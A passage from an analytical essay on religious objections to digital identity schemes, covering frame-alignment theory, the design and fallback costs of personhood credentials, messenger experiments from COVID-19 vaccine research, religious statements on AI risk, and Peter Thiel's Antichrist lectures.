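A rival explanation is that people distrust the state or a company for other reasons and use scripture to express that distrust. The British debate supports this, because MPs who did not mention the Bible made almost the same arguments as Gilbreath and Nektarios. The campaign against Aadhaar in Meghalaya also supports it, because it drew on worries about migration and privacy. Among Americans, distrust of health care was much more closely linked to refusing COVID-19 vaccines than belief in the Rapture was.

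But distrust does not explain everything. The three women in Tarko-Sale were willing to pay their taxes, yet they went to the European Court of Human Rights over numbers they did not have to use. In the survey by Billet's team, beliefs about the end of the world predicted how people responded to risk, even after the researchers controlled for conservatism.

Another possibility is that scripture and distrust each lead some people to refuse, but policy changes only when a movement combines the two. The cases in the table partly support this. Objectors without secular allies lost in Broome County and Mizoram, while schemes with secular opponents ended in Kenya and Britain. But Russia's church won a concession with no known secular ally, and Meghalaya's alliance did not prevent enrolment from reaching 84 per cent. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum won in court without needing the Pentecostal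 leafleters. Secular opposition clearly helps, but these cases do not show that adding religious objectors makes success more likely.

These comparisons are weak evidence of cause because the table's 13 cases differ in at least nine ways and include only schemes that drew a religious objection.

### How objections come together

The sociologists David Snow, Robert Benford and two colleagues studied how movements recruit people who do not start out sharing their outlook. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), they used the term frame alignment for the process of fitting a movement's account of a problem to what potential supporters already believe. They described four forms of it, and the identity disputes contain something like each:

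- Bridging connects people who have compatible complaints but no contact with each other. Parliament did this unintentionally when it referred Christian objectors to the secular petition.
- Amplification makes a value that people already hold more vivid, as Greek marchers did for freedom with the slogan "No to electronic slavery".
- Extension widens a campaign to cover other concerns of possible supporters. Kyrsoibor Pyrtuh did this in Meghalaya when he said that privacy "also encompassed belief".
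- Transformation replaces a person's old understanding with a new one, as when Hmingtei's vision turned Lalzirliana against Aadhaar.

In *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (1988), Snow and Benford argued that a frame must also give people a reason to act. A frame persuades more people when it fits the evidence they accept, their own experience and the stories they grew up with. Britons who knew Orwell's novel and remembered COVID-19 passes could find the surveillance frame familiar without being religious. Shannon offered his listeners a choice between Orwell and Revelation, and the remedy in both cases was to drop the ID.

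The theory becomes circular if a researcher's only evidence that a frame fitted is that the campaign succeeded. A fair test would measure support for different frames in advance. The British petitions could have provided a rough test, but Parliament never opened the religious petition for signatures.

Frame alignment lets people cooperate while still disagreeing about what a digital ID is. Different beliefs can also mix within one person, as the political scientist Michael Barkun described in *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003). In what he called improvisational millennialism, people assemble an account of the coming end from unrelated sources, which may include scripture, the occult, fringe science and conspiracy theories. He distinguished this from end-times beliefs based on one religious tradition or a secular ideology.

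Barkun argued that such different ideas combine because their followers accept what he called stigmatised knowledge, meaning claims they consider true although universities, governments or other authorities reject them. Official rejection can look like a sign that somebody is hiding the truth, and a person who accepts one rejected claim becomes more open to others.

Elder Parthenios, who mixes the Apocalypse with Masonic lodges, fits this description fairly well. So do the Mizoram campaigners who extended their fear of Aadhaar to measles vaccines. Butcher does not fit, because his objection rested only on his Bible and the scanner. The Adventists who reason from the Sabbath commandment to a future Sunday law do not fit either.

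If Barkun is right, an official denial should reassure people who improvise less than people who rely on one tradition, because the second group has its own teachers to correct them. Improvisation may also make alliances harder, since a privacy group can support a request for an optional number but has reasons to avoid a campaign that makes claims about Masonic lodges. The monks of Mount Athos left such claims out of their letter to the minister. None of the cases directly tests either prediction.

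### Misinformation or warning?

In February 2025, months before Starmer's announcement, a TikTok video claimed that the British government would require "digital ID implants" for banking and healthcare by 2026. Full Fact's *No, the government has not announced ‘mandatory digital ID implants by 2026’* (2025) found no evidence for the claim and noted that the video's caption included the tag "#fakenews". The fact-check doesn't mention religion, but an implant that people need for banking closely resembles the mark in Revelation 13. Similar rumours about microchips spread in Kenya and Namibia.

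The case for treating religious objections as misinformation is strongest when they rest on claims officials can check, such as whether a scheme uses implants. False claims can do harm, as when parents in Nalzawl kept more than 20 children from a measles-rubella vaccine. The National Audit Office warns that unclear communication will undermine trust even in a technically sound system.

The same fact-check shows the limits of correction. Its correction about implants remained true. It also quoted the government as saying that a bill then before Parliament would not create "a mandatory digital ID system", which was accurate about the bill but out of date as a guide to policy by September.

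Other critics see real risks behind both religious and secular objections. *The problem with digital-IDs* (Roberts, 2026) draws on research in ten African countries to argue that governments promise a voluntary ID and then let it become necessary for banking, travel and healthcare. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British privacy group, cites deaths in India after people lost grain subsidies because they had no Aadhaar number or the system could not read their fingerprints. It also reports that British doctors' surgeries wrongly rejected patients' eVisas. The Catholic Herald article makes a similar case against the British plan, citing security failures in the government's login system.

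These harms are serious, but Roberts goes too far in suggesting that digital ID consistently excludes people. His examples leave out people who gain access to services through it. The British government says one adult in ten has no physical photo ID and can struggle to prove who they are, and many Kenyan Nubians wanted documents that officials would not give them.

A correct prediction also does not show that the religious reading behind it is reliable. Someone who expects every identity system to expand will be right about those that do, but cannot tell in advance which ones will. The British government promised that its wartime identity cards would be temporary, but they outlasted the war by seven years. Hinds told MPs that Britain's next scheme issued only about 15,000 cards before the government ended it.

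The two sides often judge different claims. Some are questions of fact, such as whether a card contains a tracking device, while others are forecasts, such as whether a later government will extend the card's use, which laws and budgets make more or less likely. Butcher's objection was neither, and no factual correction or privacy law would have resolved it. Describing him as an early critic of surveillance would make him sound more reasonable to secular readers, but it would leave out what he said.

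Officials can sometimes help an objector without deciding whether the objection is misinformed. Elizabeth Anderson of the Digital Poverty Alliance, a British charity, welcomed the cancellation because an estimated 19 million British adults lack the devices, internet access or skills to get online. A way to prove the right to work without a phone would have helped many of them, as well as a Christian who feared the Mark of the Beast.

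## What the cases imply for personhood credentials

Britain's cancelled digital ID would have shown employers who somebody was and whether they could work. Websites troubled by bots often need to know only that each account belongs to a different living person. A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are, and each issuer gives a person only one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) named the idea and set its rules, building on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s.

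### The 2024 proposal

Like Nick Pickles at World, Adler and colleagues worried that websites could no longer tell cheap AI-run accounts from people. Their design relies on AI being unable, as of 2024, to pass as a person face to face or break well-made cryptography. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses Sam Altman's ties to both OpenAI and World ID, and endorses no particular system.

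A personhood credential involves three parties. An issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company, checks that an applicant is a person who has not already had a credential from it. The holder keeps the credential, usually on a phone. A service, such as a social network, accepts it as proof of personhood. The holder uses a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

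Adler and colleagues want several issuers because both alternatives have serious faults. If people could get unlimited credentials, issuers would need little personal information, but one person could run thousands of accounts. A single issuer that gave each person one credential would make cheating hardest, but anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. With a few issuers, each person can hold a few credentials, so a website that accepts three issuers might give one person three accounts. Adler and colleagues consider this tolerable in return for letting people choose an issuer.

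### Enrolling and using the credential

In one version that Adler and colleagues sketch, the process works like this:

1. The applicant gives the issuer evidence of being a person. It can be an identity document, a body scan or the word of people who have already enrolled.
2. The issuer checks whether this person has enrolled before. If it relies on tax numbers, it can mark a number as used without noting which credential the owner received.
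3. The applicant's phone creates a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that its private key matches a public key on the list, without revealing which.
5. The phone also sends a pseudonym for that website, which stores it and can refuse a second account under the same one.
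6. The credential expires after a set time and the holder has to renew it, which limits the use of stolen or sold credentials.

The fourth step uses a zero-knowledge proof, as World ID does. Suppose Anna has a red card and a green card that look the same to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them to Anna and asks whether he swapped them. If the cards were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the cards differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. The phone does something comparable in a single calculation, proving to the website that the holder is on the issuer's list without revealing which entry is theirs.

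The phone makes the pseudonym by combining its private key *s* with the website's name *d* in a one-way function *H*, and sends the result, *n* = *H*(*s*, *d*). The same person always has the same *n* at one website, so the website can spot a second account or keep out somebody it has banned. A website with a different name receives an *n* that looks unrelated. Nobody can calculate *s* from *n*, and the zero-knowledge proof also shows that the phone calculated *n* correctly. The issuer does not know *s*, so it cannot work out anyone's pseudonyms.

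### What exists in late 2026

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) still lists personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed. Many of the parts now exist, and World ID combines several of them, but it starts with an iris scan.

A 2024 law requires every European Union member state to provide a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a state-issued identity record unique to each person within that country. A European Commission discussion paper concluded that proving possession of this record would be enough to show that someone is human, as long as repeated use is limited.

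A website that requested records directly from wallets would have to register with the authorities, under rules that apply from December 24, and could recognise a record it had seen before. Porcelli proposes putting a registered issuer between websites and wallets. The issuer would check the record and then sign a limited number of digital tokens, which the person's browser would spend at websites. It would sign the tokens without seeing them, much as somebody can sign a document through an envelope lined with carbon paper, so it could not recognise them later.

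The EU's wallets cannot yet enforce a limit per person, because people can delete one pseudonym and return to the same issuer under another. The European Commission has published two specifications for zero-knowledge proofs, but neither covers pseudonyms. One method takes less than a second on a phone, but it reveals at least one personal detail, and the EU's model wallet app has not enabled it.

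Browser developers are working on a different approach called PACT, which Mozilla described in June 2026. It would let people show anonymously that they have something scarce, such as a subscription or a phone number, so a believer could use it without a body scan or a state identity number. But as Porcelli points out, subscriptions and phone numbers cost an attacker no more than anyone else.

### Which objections the design meets

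| Design choice | Objection it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A separate pseudonym for each service | Metropolitan Nektarios's fear of a single key to every record | The phone still holds a secret number |
| Enrolment without a biometric | Liberty Buchanan's refusal of finger imaging | The other methods need documents or people to vouch |
| Several issuers | Gilson's distrust of one private company | Everyone must still accept one of them |
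| Uses that nobody can link | Greek marchers' fear of surveillance | Websites can still track browsers and network addresses |

The pseudonyms in personhood credentials are a larger concession than the chip-free identity cards in Serbia and Romania, which still carry a personal number. Robert Callahan objected to a universal number for human beings, and these credentials do not need one. The three women in Tarko-Sale might still refuse them, since they objected to numbers they never had to use.

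Avoiding biometrics is harder than the proposal suggests. Many identity documents themselves depend on a number or a scan, so an Indian issuer that relied on Aadhaar would not help Kapzuala, who refused both. People who reject both state documents and body scans have to rely on vouching. Adler and colleagues consider vouching strong evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that they have enrolled only once, because someone with two separate circles of friends could get two credentials.

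Better privacy would not have satisfied Beverly Butcher, because he would still have had to join the system even if it concealed his name.

### Having to hold some credential

Someone who can choose among several issuers may still be unable to refuse a credential altogether. Adler and colleagues see less risk of exclusion if services require a credential only for extra features and keep the basic service open to everyone. But they also describe how an optional credential could become hard to avoid. Other users might discount what unverified people write, or call it disinformation. Owners of trustworthy AI assistants would have a reason to verify them, which would make the remaining assistants look suspicious and push their owners to verify them too. The separate decisions of people who want to be believed could produce this pressure without any law or coordination.

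*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists coercion among the risks of such systems and argues that consent is not valid if people have no workable way to opt out. It also warns of function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents in China, describes function creep as a governance risk that "cannot be solved at the protocol layer". Even if cryptography stops a website from learning a visitor's name, a bank, an employer and a supermarket can each still decide to require proof of personhood.

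*We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, a Noema essay on the spread of AI agents, describes proof of personhood as "constitutional infrastructure that will shape who can act, speak, transact" and treats this as a reason to design it carefully. A reader who expects the Mark of the Beast could accept the same description and conclude that nobody should build the technology.

Porcelli's proposal would also let a government stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity record, although their existing tokens would work until they expired. Gilson asked who could disable a World ID account, and Europeans who relied on these tokens could have the same concern about their own governments. Porcelli also acknowledges that the system would exclude anyone without a wallet. A Greek who refuses the Personal Number would probably also refuse a state-issued wallet.

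Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, attributes much of the danger to the rule of one identity per person. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he argues that lost privacy, coercion and errors remain risks even with zero-knowledge proofs, and that they are much the same whether the system starts from a passport or a body scan. Biometric Update describes the essay as partly a criticism of World. Buterin prefers several kinds of identity, with none dominant. Adler and colleagues similarly favor having several issuers, but neither proposal ensures that someone who refuses every kind of identity can still take part.

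A law could guarantee an alternative for people who lack or refuse a credential. The Meghalaya High Court's interim order on scholarships already protects people "unable or unwilling" to produce an Aadhaar number, and a similar rule could cover banks, shops and public services online. A later parliament could repeal the law, but that would at least take a public decision, whereas dependence on a credential can grow without one.

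### What 23 interviewees wanted

In *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) report what they believe is the first user study of these credentials. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States, Britain and the European Union, for about 90 minutes each. Participants watched an explanatory video, then discussed six possible uses: banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employment checks. They also sketched designs and completed a short survey.

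Most participants trusted a government above any other issuer, with non-profit organisations second. They generally preferred to enrol with a government document, except for social media and chatbots. One participant, P19, did not want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance". P6 feared that a small group of issuers would gain power that they could later abuse. P18 had heard of World ID but preferred older methods such as email, because she did not know how much privacy the iris scan gave her. Several participants suggested credentials that expire, and many wanted the level of checking to vary by service.

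These answers support the case for several issuers, but they are very weak evidence about religious objectors. Ide and Sharma recorded participants' age, gender, country, education and technical background, but not their religion, and they report no questions or comments about religion. If one person in a hundred objected on religious grounds, a random sample of 23 would have a 79 per cent chance of including no objectors (0.99^23). The actual sample was not random. Eighty-seven per cent of participants had a bachelor's degree and 65 per cent had a technology background, which the researchers acknowledge limits how far the findings apply to other people.

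The preference for government issuers could mislead a designer who relied only on this study. Many of the people who refused Aadhaar, Greece's Personal Number or Huduma Namba did so partly because a government ran it.

### The cost of a fallback route

A fallback route would give objectors the same service without the credential, but website operators may worry that bots would use it too. On an imaginary website with 10 million users, 99 per cent show a credential and get one account each. The other 1 per cent, or 100,000 people, use a fallback with weaker checks, and the operator assumes that each could obtain up to three accounts. If they all obtained three, they would hold 300,000 accounts. The 200,000 extra accounts would equal 2 per cent of the website's users.

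If a share *f* of users takes the fallback and each can get *c* accounts, the number of extra accounts is at most *f*(*c* − 1) times the number of users. One per cent is a plausible starting value for *f*, since fewer than 1 per cent of people in Mizoram refused Aadhaar. More people might use a fallback that had no drawbacks for them, but even if 5 per cent did and each got three accounts, the extra accounts would equal 10 per cent of the number of users.

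A website that accepted credentials from three issuers would already let each of its 10 million users open three accounts, adding 20 million extra accounts in the worst case. An operator who accepts that risk to give users a choice of issuers can hardly reject an honest fallback because it might add 200,000.

Attackers can use the fallback as well. The calculation treats *f* as the share of sincere objectors, but anybody can claim to object. It also assumes that the website can limit each person to three accounts, but to do that the website must recognise people who apply again, and fallback users have declined the check that would let it. If 500 attackers each posed as 1,000 people and took three accounts for each, they would have 1.5 million accounts, or 15 per cent of the number of genuine users, and nothing in the calculation limits them to that number.

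Porcelli shows mathematically that the number of identities one person can have at a website is at most the sum of the limits set by the issuers it accepts. This limit holds only if every issuer is honest and knows each person under a single pseudonym. A fallback for objectors works like one more issuer, but it fails the second condition. A website with an open fallback would not know who its objectors were, whereas Alberta knew who its exempt Hutterite drivers were.

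Checking that every applicant is human would not solve the problem either. Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, verified people by having them all solve puzzles at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that hidden pools of accounts soon formed, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid real people to keep proving that they were unique. Poor people who rented out their accounts would have passed any test of personhood. According to Porcelli, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts by May 2022. A forum summary, *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), reports that three of them held about 19 per cent of the accounts and 24 per cent of the rewards.

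### Caps, vouching and waiting

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* offers a useful way to compare safeguards, by how much an attacker would have to pay for a second, third or thousandth account. Buterin's ideal is that *N* identities should be *N*² times as hard to get as one. If the first took an hour's effort, three would take nine hours and a thousand would take a million. This would let an ordinary person get a spare identity while preventing a bot farm from getting thousands.

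The table applies three possible safeguards to the imaginary website, using invented settings. Each false person can still get three accounts unless the daily limit prevents it.

| Safeguard | Setting | Most false accounts | Burden on honest objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 300,000 fallback accounts in total | 300,000 (3%) | Places may run out |
| In-person vouching | Each credential holder may vouch for one person, and 1% sell their vouch | 297,000 (3%) | They must find somebody to vouch |
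| Slower issuance | 500 accounts a day, each lasting a year | 182,500 (1.8%) | Up to 200 days' wait if all 100,000 apply at once for one account each |

The totals are similar, but the safeguards would work very differently under attack. A cap sets a firm maximum, but each false account takes little effort to obtain until the places run out. False accounts also take little effort to obtain under slow issuance. Because neither safeguard distinguishes attackers from objectors, a flood of false applications would use up the places or lengthen the queue, and objectors would be harmed first.

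Vouching comes closest to Buterin's ideal of rising costs, because an attacker must find and bribe another person for every false applicant. Its limit is less certain, because it depends on how many people would sell their vouch. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of vouching and similar methods, centers on the question "Who verifies the verifier?" If fallback users could vouch for others, one dishonest applicant could admit a second, who could admit a third. The website would need to let only credential holders vouch, and withdraw that right from anyone who vouched for a false person.

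That restriction is a problem for communities where nearly everyone refuses. In Nalzawl, where families who feared Aadhaar gathered, people might not have known any credential holders. Proof of Humanity, a system with roughly 17,000 members in 2022, requires a public video of the applicant's face as well as vouching, and the Hutterites of Wilson Colony could not provide one.

Another possibility is a "pseudonym party", a gathering at which organisers close the doors at a set time and give each person one token on the way out. If every gathering takes place at the same time, nobody can attend two. The organisers need no names, numbers or scans. They would still have to choose the day carefully, since a Saturday event would exclude Adventists and observant Jews. Attackers could also pay people to attend, but they would need a different person at a gathering for each false account.

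This website would probably do best with in-person vouching or gatherings, a generous cap as a backstop, and one account per person instead of three. The operator could also limit how many messages a new account sends. It should not ask whether an objection is religious or sincere. A court can hear evidence about one miner's conscience, but a website can't do that for 100,000 applicants, and a dishonest applicant could quickly learn the right answers.

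### Religious bodies as issuers

A church, mosque or temple might seem a natural issuer for people who distrust governments and technology companies. Many congregations have known their members for years and meet them in person every week, so they could confirm that somebody exists without a scan or a state document. Non-profits ranked second in Ide and Sharma's interviews, which gives some reason to think people would accept an issuer outside government.

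Trust would probably increase most among people who are uneasy but undecided. In the American vaccine surveys, faith-based approaches appealed to many hesitant churchgoers but to few people who refused outright. Some of the firmest objectors might also have had no church to turn to, since Buchanan did not regularly attend one and Lalzirliana had left his over enrolment.

A religious issuer could also look more like the beast of Revelation 13 than a tax office does, because the power that controls trade in that chapter also enforces worship. Some Adventists identify the beast with the papacy, so a credential from a Catholic diocese would alarm them more than one from a bank. Orthodox believers who think their own Synod has compromised might react similarly to a credential from the Church of Greece.

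Somebody would have to decide which religious bodies could issue credentials. A website that accepted only large churches would leave out small groups such as Mizoram's Delete Church, as well as people with no religion. If it accepted any group that called itself a church, an attacker could start one and issue thousands of credentials to people who do not exist. A government that chose the approved issuers would be favoring some religions over others, which in the United States would invite a constitutional challenge.

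The credential would also give clergy new power over their members. Some Russian priests withheld communion over taxpayer numbers, and control of a credential would give priests another way to demand obedience. A member who lost their faith or reported abuse might lose access to websites. Short expiry dates would make this worse, because members would have to keep going back for renewal. The right to switch issuers would help only if the member had an acceptable alternative.

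Privacy is another difficulty. Porcelli notes that a token reveals which issuer signed it, so a token from a national issuer reveals the holder's country. Any website that received a token from a mosque could infer that the holder was probably a Muslim, which could be dangerous in some countries. Researchers are working on proofs that hide the issuer among a group of accepted ones, but the Commission's specification for wallets leaves them out. Until such proofs are available, churches, charities, libraries and trade unions could share one issuer with a common signing key, so that a token would not show where somebody had enrolled.

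Religious bodies could do more good with less risk by hosting enrolment than by controlling it. A congregation could lend its hall for a gathering open to everybody, where independent organisers hand out the tokens and keep no record of anyone's faith. The clergy would have no list of credentials and no power to revoke them. Believers could enrol among people they know, and anyone who regretted it could let the token expire without asking a priest.

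## Speaking to religious publics about AI risk

A congregation can host enrolment for a personhood credential without its pastor recommending the credential. Who is speaking matters much more for warnings about AI, because few listeners can check for themselves whether a future system might escape human control. No published experiment appears to have tested such warnings on religious audiences. The closest evidence comes from COVID-19 research that randomly varied who endorsed vaccination.

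### Experiments on messengers

*Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) tested whether sharing an audience's religion makes a scientist more persuasive. In May and June 2021, the researchers recruited 1,765 unvaccinated Americans online who described themselves as Christian and at least moderately religious. Everyone read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about the vaccines, and read a short essay on medical experts' support for them.

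For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Collins was a Christian, and he began the video by declaring his "trust in Jesus as the source of all truth". This group's version of the essay also included figures showing that many medical experts are religious. The table shows how much higher this group scored than the others on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference | Confidence interval |
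|---|---|---|
| Belief that Collins shared their values | 14.2 points | 12.1 to 16.3 |
| Trust in Collins | 8.42 points | 6.11 to 10.72 |
| Willingness to encourage others to get vaccinated | 1.69 points | 0.27 to 3.11 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 1.45 points | 0.16 to 2.73 |

The religious cue improved Collins's reputation far more than it increased people's intention to get vaccinated. The 1.45-point rise in intention is equivalent to one or two people in every hundred moving from certain refusal to certain acceptance while everyone else stayed the same. The study did not measure whether anyone went on to get the vaccine. The effects were larger among more religious participants, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach committed believers, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance for vaccination intention.

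Chu and colleagues think the cue worked by making Collins seem to share the audience's values. They estimated that this route raised vaccination intention by 3.37 points, more than twice the total effect. If that estimate is right, the cue must also have lowered intention by nearly two points in some other way. Alternatively, people who warmed to Collins may have rated everything about the message more highly. The researchers assigned the cue at random but could not assign the feeling of shared values, so this part of their explanation is less secure.

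Clergy can also deliver the message themselves. For *The Messenger Matters*, Viskupič and Wiltse showed 709 unvaccinated voters in South Dakota an endorsement of vaccination in April 2021, with the same wording attributed to a political, religious or medical leader. The religious leader's endorsement increased interest in vaccination, even though that leader's church, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, was not especially popular. Respondents gave it an average of 41 points out of 100, compared with 47 for Senator John Thune and 56 for the state medical association, according to the paper's appendix. The church is a mainline denomination despite its name, and about a third of the sample was evangelical, so a religious leader may have some influence outside their own church. But the study covered only one state, and its fairly small sample was divided among several messages.

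Research on masks supports the same conclusion. *The impact of Muslim and Christian religious leaders responding to COVID-19*, a study from Israel, cites an American finding that messages from religious leaders reduced white evangelicals' resistance to masks more than government or patriotic messages did.

It is less clear that religion itself causes the effect. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 1,480 Republicans, in which endorsements from leading Republicans raised participants' intention to get vaccinated. Any valued identity that the speaker and listener share may have some effect. Many white evangelicals are also Republicans, and these experiments do not show whether a pastor or a senator would persuade them more.

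Endorsements can also fail. *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines* found that none of the endorsements tested in its first survey made a detectable difference. Most respondents already wanted the vaccine, which left little room for endorsements to increase demand. The paper also reports a negative effect for endorsements by non-state authorities, so a messenger outside government is not necessarily a safe choice.

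Clergy may already be giving the opposite advice. *Between Healthcare Practitioners and Clergy* reports a survey of 531 American evangelicals in September 2021. Those who sought information from religious leaders were less likely to be vaccinated, while those who reported more support for vaccination within their faith were more likely to be. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the vaccine may have gone to their pastor for that reason. However, clergy seem to have rarely opposed vaccination outright. Kraig Beyerlein, a sociologist at the University of Notre Dame, found that 30 per cent of American congregants heard only encouragement from faith leaders or fellow members, about a third heard both encouragement and discouragement, and 5 per cent heard only discouragement.

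### What carries over to AI

Vaccination is one specific act that protects a person's own health, and in 2021 most medical authorities recommended it. People who warn about AI usually ask for something less definite, such as support for a law, and experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy. The small increase in vaccination intention is therefore weak evidence of how many people would support an AI policy. The increase in trust is more likely to carry over to AI, since people who can't judge a technical argument have to decide whose judgement to rely on.

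AI organisations may find it harder than doctors do to present their work as compatible with faith. Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 76 per cent of American doctors said they believed in God, which makes the case easy for medicine. An AI organisation could make the same appeal only if it had an accurate figure for belief among its own researchers. Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, and Gilson already found it suspicious that Sam Altman was selling a remedy for AI fakery.

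Most of the American churchgoers in Lifeway's survey were already concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. A speaker may therefore need to focus less on raising concern than on explaining which dangers are most serious and what could reduce them.

An experiment on AI could settle some of this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a usable design, although it studies descriptions of AI as humanlike rather than religion. Participants answer questions about AI, read a randomly assigned packet about its risks, and then answer again. A researcher could keep the packet's facts the same and change only the speaker's religion, or replace a plain description of a catastrophe with one that uses the language of Revelation.

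If the true effect on intention is the 1.45 points that Chu and colleagues estimated, a new study of the same size and precision as theirs would detect it only about 60 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance, the study would need roughly 2,800 people, and more to compare religious groups.

Denomination may be the wrong way to group religious people in research on attitudes to AI. Sociologists quoted by Religion News Service (2023) found that an evangelical and a Catholic with the same view of the Bible would probably have similar attitudes to vaccines in general. Surveys should ask people how they read scripture as well as which church they attend.

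### What religious bodies say about AI

Many religious organisations have positions on AI, and most of these do not rest on end-times prophecy. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. They insisted that people must remain morally responsible for what AI does, and took seriously some researchers' fear that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival. They also warned against treating AI as a substitute for God, citing Revelation 13:15, in which the land beast makes an image of the sea beast speak. The passage about the Mark begins in the next verse, but the departments did not connect AI with it.

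Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal papal letter on doctrine or ethics. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which applied Catholic teaching to the social problems of industrial society. RSIS, a Singapore research school, lists human dignity, slavery and labour among the Vatican's concerns. Chris Olah, an atheist and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the encyclical's launch. Leo has also urged AI companies to build strong ethical guardrails into their models (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

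American evangelical leaders have addressed the loss of control more directly. In 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Donald Trump that the country should rapidly develop AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (quoted in Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed the letter. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention had passed a more general resolution urging Christians to help shape AI instead of only reacting to its effects.

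Jewish and Christian leaders issued a statement in Rome on October 23, 2025, saying that governments, businesses and believers must keep AI safe and "under responsible human control" (Rome Summit on AI Ethics, *Joint Statement on AI Ethics*, 2025). The signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Rabbi David Bashevkin (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). Kristine Torjesen, who heads BioLogos, the organisation Francis Collins founded to connect science and Christianity, signed too. Two Catholic scholars from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, also signed (EPPC, 2025).

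Some religious leaders worry about how AI describes religion. At a meeting in Vatican City, Gerrit Gong, an apostle of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, called for a test of whether AI models portray faith traditions accurately and respectfully. A programme to make AI safe for believers might therefore include issues such as religious portrayal, which safety researchers seldom discuss.

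Muslim and Jewish representatives joined the Vatican in endorsing the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023. Its principles, such as transparency, accountability and privacy, apply mainly to ordinary AI systems. The endorsement is weak evidence of how Muslims who expect the Dajjal would respond to a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, goes further than any of these documents. More than 800 people signed its call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They included Father Paolo Benanti, whom Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described as the Pope's AI adviser, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon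 and Glenn Beck. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that the signatories' stated fears included unemployment, loss of freedom and dignity, and loss of human control. Benanti's signature doesn't show which of these reasons convinced him to support the conditional ban.

These statements are not wholly independent evidence of religious opinion. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, organised the Statement on Superintelligence and hosts the evangelical letter on its website. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) reports that the institute's project on traditional religions and AI brought together religious leaders, computer scientists and policy specialists in Washington in June 2026. This is no reason to doubt the signatories' sincerity,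 but the number of statements partly reflects one organisation's work, and leaders' signatures don't show what their congregations think.

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, uses Christian prophecy to argue against AI regulation. He gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in autumn 2025, and journalists obtained recordings. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as calling the Antichrist of this century "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His argument runs roughly like this:

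1. Nuclear weapons, climate change and AI make people afraid that the world will end.
2. Frightened people look for an authority strong enough to prevent it. Since any country might build the dangerous technology, that authority has to cover the whole world.
3. Nobody could escape or compete with a world government, so it would become a tyranny.
4. The Antichrist will take power by "talking about Armageddon non-stop" and promising to prevent it.
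5. People who campaign for global limits on technology are therefore helping him, whether or not they mean to.

For the fourth step, Thiel relies on 1 Thessalonians 5:3, in which Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are talking of "peace and safety". The verse is especially awkward for AI safety campaigners. According to the Christian magazine Seen & Unseen, Thiel also used a 2024 interview to cite *One World or None*, a 1946 film whose makers wanted nations to unite against atomic war. He thought a world government formed this way would be the greatest danger of all.

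Thiel called the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In his third lecture, he said that tax treaties, sanctions and the surveillance of payments had made wealth very hard to hide, and he connected this loss of financial freedom to the Mark of the Beast. A plan to monitor AI chips worldwide could also remind his listeners of the Mark, even if it had nothing to do with ordinary purchases.

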